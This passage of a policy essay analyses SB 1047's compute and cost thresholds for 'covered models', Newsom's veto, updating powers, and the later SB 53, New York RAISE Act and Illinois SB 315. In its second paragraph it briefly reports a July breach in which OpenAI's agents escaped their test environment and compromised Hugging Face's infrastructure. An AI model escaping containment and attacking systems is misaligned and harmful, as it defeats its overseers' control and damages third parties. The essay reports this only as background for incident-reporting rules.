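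The essay *Balancing safety and privacy* cites the Bank Secrecy Act and laws against child sexual abuse material as precedents for a stronger approach. These laws require companies to record or report suspicious activity. The essay also warns that monitoring people's conversations with AI systems could conflict with their reasonable expectations of privacy.

Arnold called for mandatory reporting in August 2026. One of the recent incidents was a July breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI also quotes Arnold asking for more visibility into how companies use models internally. SB 1047's reporting rule did not depend on public release, so it could have applied to such a breach if the model was large enough. OpenAI might have disputed whether the breach demonstrably raised the risk of mass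 casualties or comparable harm. If a developer had failed to report, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty only by showing that the failure itself had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

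## Compute and cost thresholds, the veto and later laws

The bill's duties applied only to "covered models". Over the summer, the legislature changed the definition of that term, along with the standard of care. After the veto, Bullock and colleagues compared the two versions in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. They considered only how a law could identify frontier models, not how to regulate them.

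### Two definitions of a covered model

The version that the Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that met at least one of two tests:

- its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of training compute; or
- its training used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, judged by common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

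The second test dealt with improvements in efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Because the second test was an alternative to the first, it could only add models to the law's coverage, which guarded against covering too few.

In June the legislature dropped that test and added a cost condition. The final text required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a price above $100 million for that computing power, at average cloud prices when training began. The added condition could only narrow the law's coverage, which guarded against covering too much. As computing gets cheaper, a small company might one day train a model on 10^26 FLOP for a few million dollars, and the cost condition would exempt it.

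These hypothetical models show the difference:

| Training compute | Price per 10^18 FLOP | Training cost | May text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $0.40 | $80 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.20 | $240 million | Covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but as good as the 2024 standard | $1.20 | $60 million | Covered | Not covered |

At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million. At lower prices, whether the law covers a model depends on the cost floor. At 40 cents, for example, a model would need more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered.

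Under the final text's separate rule for fine-tuning, a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and became its developer. An early June version had set the threshold at 25 percent of the compute used for the original model, which an outside company could not calculate unless the original developer disclosed its figure. The $10 million condition would have excluded no one at first, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million at $1 per 10^18 FLOP. It would have an effect only if the price fell below about 33 cents.

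### Whether the cost floor mattered at first

Bullock and colleagues wrote that the cost floor did not change the definition's scope in the short term, because training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a different conclusion in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* in June 2024, citing a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. If the lower figure was right, the floor immediately excluded models trained with between 10^26 and about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

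The cost of 10^26 FLOP depends on the assumed chip speed and rental price. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, 10^26 FLOP cost about $139 million at a rental price of $2 an hour and about $69 million at $1. The bill used average market prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a developer close to the cost threshold would have had some room to choose a favourable estimate.

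In 2024 no developer was that close. The most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, according to the definitions paper. The first to pass 10^26 was Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. So the claim overstated how certain prices were, but it was correct that the floor excluded no existing model.

Compute is also harder to count than it looks. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run. The paper argues that developers could use these exclusions to hide much of their work from regulators. SB 1047 did not say whether such compute counted. Including it could push a model just below the threshold over it, but would not matter for a model already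 far above.

### How the definitions would have aged

The May definition compared new models with one trained on more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", but no such model seems to have existed that year. Developers would have had to estimate its benchmark scores by extrapolating from smaller models.

Suppose courts and developers had agreed on a standard anyway. Algorithmic efficiency has often doubled about every 16 months, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At that rate, matching the 2024 standard would have taken:

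| Time after May 2024 | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 16 months | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 years | about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4 years | about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP |

The May definition would therefore have covered more and more models well behind the frontier. This was tolerable in the spring text because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the developer of such a model could claim the limited duty exemption. Once the legislature removed the exemption, the same definition would have put the full set of duties on all of these developers.

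Over time, the final definition would have had the opposite effect. The $100 million floor rose only with inflation, so as computing became cheaper, developers could have trained larger models without being covered by the law. Gains in efficiency would have added to this. If prices halved and efficiency doubled, a model just under the floor would be as good as one that had previously cost four times as much. Mowshowitz thought this might not matter much in practice, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on each model. That seems right for the leaders, but the models that escaped the law would come from efficient competitors slightly behind them.

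Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 FLOP when Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado uses these figures to argue that a fixed threshold will soon cover too many models. SB 1047's cost floor would have partly addressed that problem, since some of the 200 will presumably cost too little to reach it.

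It did not address distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. A distilled model can inherit much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Even the May text might not have covered distilled models, because its second test was based on the performance expected from the quantity of compute, and a distilled model's performance comes from imitating the large model. Training compute is also a weaker guide to the abilities of reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question.

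JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives another example, in which researchers beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark by combining six openly available models, each below 10^26 FLOP. This is weaker evidence against the threshold than it seems, because the law would not have covered GPT-4o under the compute test either. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before any model had passed 10^26 FLOP.

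### Who could change the numbers

Thresholds in technology law go out of date quickly. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and ordinary computers improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, according to Bullock and colleagues, "ineffective at best".

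SB 1047's final text required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute figures for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute dangerous models had used, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures stayed in force.

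But the agency could not change the dollar figures. Apart from the annual adjustment for inflation, only a new statute could do that. This limited the agency's power more than the definitions paper makes clear. Once 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million or less, lowering the compute threshold would not have covered any more models, because any smaller training run would have cost less than $100 million. The agency could have exempted models by raising the threshold, but it could not have extended the law to the efficient model in the first table.

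LawAI staff later described this part of the bill incorrectly. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) told Newsom's working group that the final bill didn't provide for any updates except inflation adjustments. The bill required annual updates, and the definitions paper, which Arnold co-wrote, quotes the clause. The best defense of the claim is that the cost floor left the agency little ability to widen the law.

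The mistake does not undermine their general argument. Arnold and Bernardo called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and answered the usual objections. Legislators worry that an agency will apply a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots. A clause stating the law's purpose can prevent this, for example by limiting updates to the most advanced models in at least one field. Regular, scheduled reviews make changes easier for companies to predict, and access to experts helps an agency that lacks technical staff. SB 1047 already had most of these features, so it is odder that the comments treated it as a law with no way to update it.

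### The *Loper Bright* hypothetical

A federal version of SB 1047 would have faced another difficulty. Under a rule known as *Chevron* deference, federal courts used to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

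Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today it would probably decide for itself which reading was correct.

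They then imagine that Congress passes a law with SB 1047's May definition but does not explicitly let any agency decide how much compute meets the 2024 standard in a given year. Suppose an agency announces that 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP is enough in 2028, and a developer whose model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP sues (the figures are illustrative). The agency would have to argue that Congress implicitly gave it the power to set the number. It might win, but such challenges are more likely to succeed than before, and an agency that expects to be sued may regulate more timidly.

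Congress could solve most of this by granting the power explicitly. But a power to set compute figures might not let the agency switch to a different measure if compute stopped being useful. A very broad power raises a problem under the *major questions doctrine*, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. For example, if an agency had used a compute threshold for ten years and then added a capability test to cover a new kind of AI, a sceptical court might strike down the change.

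*Loper Bright* did not apply to SB 1047 itself, because it concerns federal agencies that interpret federal statutes, while the Government Operations Agency would have applied a California statute under state administrative law. In *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), California's Supreme Court held that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, but that courts owe more deference to regulations made under a power the legislature has delegated. The final bill explicitly delegated the power over compute figures, so a challenge to a new figure would probably have concerned whether the agency had followed the bill's criteria.

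### Newsom's objection

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's definition more than to its duties. He asked whether the law should depend on "the cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress.

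The definitions paper discusses the same choice in more detail:

| Criterion | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it | It is only a rough guide to capability, and a rougher one to risk |
| Capability | It stays relevant when training becomes more efficient | Nobody can measure it until the model exists, and good benchmarks are hard to write |
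| Risk | It could leave out models that are capable but demonstrably safe | It is even harder to measure than capability |
| Novelty | Models drop out of the law as regulators come to understand them | Somebody has to decide what counts as unknown |
| Deployment | It shows how many people a model could affect, and in what way | It rarely says enough about the danger on its own |

Newsom was right that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, and the paper makes the same point. But several of SB 1047's duties began before training, when there is no model to test for risk. A law that protects models from theft during training, for example, needs a criterion that developers can apply in advance. Newsom's description also leaves out the bill's rule for trained models, which banned their release only if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

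Newsom's point about deployment suits a different type of law. Whether a model handles medical records matters a great deal for privacy, but much less for whether someone can use the model to design a pathogen. Arnold and Bernardo similarly say in their comments that a policy on algorithmic discrimination and one on cyberattacks should cover different systems. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, saw a choice between requiring developers to build the most capable models safely and letting them build unsafe ones before imposing restrictions.

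The objection about small, specialised models is harder to answer. SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained cheaply on genetic data, however dangerous it was. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, dealt with this by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. California could have done the same. Arnold and Bernardo suggested using compute as a first filter and then testing the capabilities of the models above it. This would bring fewer harmless models under the law but would still miss a dangerous model below the filter.

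### The laws passed since

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost floor.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
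| Financial test | Over $100 million of computing for the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Who can change the threshold | A state agency | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
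| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of computing cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

New York came closest to copying SB 1047. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered models that had used more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing, as well as models distilled from them. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the $100 million minimum and the distillation rule. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. None of the three laws now has such a ban.

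The revenue test applies to the company instead of the model. SB 1047's final text would not have covered the model in the first table that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $80 million. SB 53 covers it, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue only has to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, while a company with $600 million also has to publish and follow a full safety framework. If the same model had cost $240 million, SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on both companies. None of the three state laws covers the efficient model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

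SB 53's new definition is clearer about what to count. A developer adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to that of the original run. If the original run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later training used another 2 × 10^25, the model exceeds the threshold. SB 1047's wording left that case unclear. Illinois uses almost the same language as SB 53, as both the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* show.

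These laws do little to address Newsom's complaint. They still use compute, and they apply only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and designed for general use. A specialised biology model would fall outside SB 53 at any size, whereas SB 1047 could have covered a very large one. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. The biggest change was in the burden on developers. A crude threshold does less damage when it mainly triggers disclosure, and the disclosures can supply some of the evidence that Newsom wanted. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes producing such evidence for future policy as one of the law's aims.

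The penalties are also much smaller. Their fixed caps avoid the link to training costs that Weil had criticised, but they do not reflect risk either.

The states have gone backwards on letting agencies update which developers their laws cover. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General do this by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the legislature removed this power in response to opponents' concerns and replaced it with an annual report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Illinois's emergency management agency can also only recommend changes. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules, but as the definitions paper notes, a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute.

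The same committee analysis presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. Arnold and Bernardo had commented on the draft of the group's report, but the criteria for updating SB 53 suggest that they did not influence the law. The draft listed three considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can determine its status, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo proposed adding four more, including how closely a threshold tracks risk and how hard it is to evade. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives update criteria that closely follow the original three and do not list risk-tracking or evasion. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.
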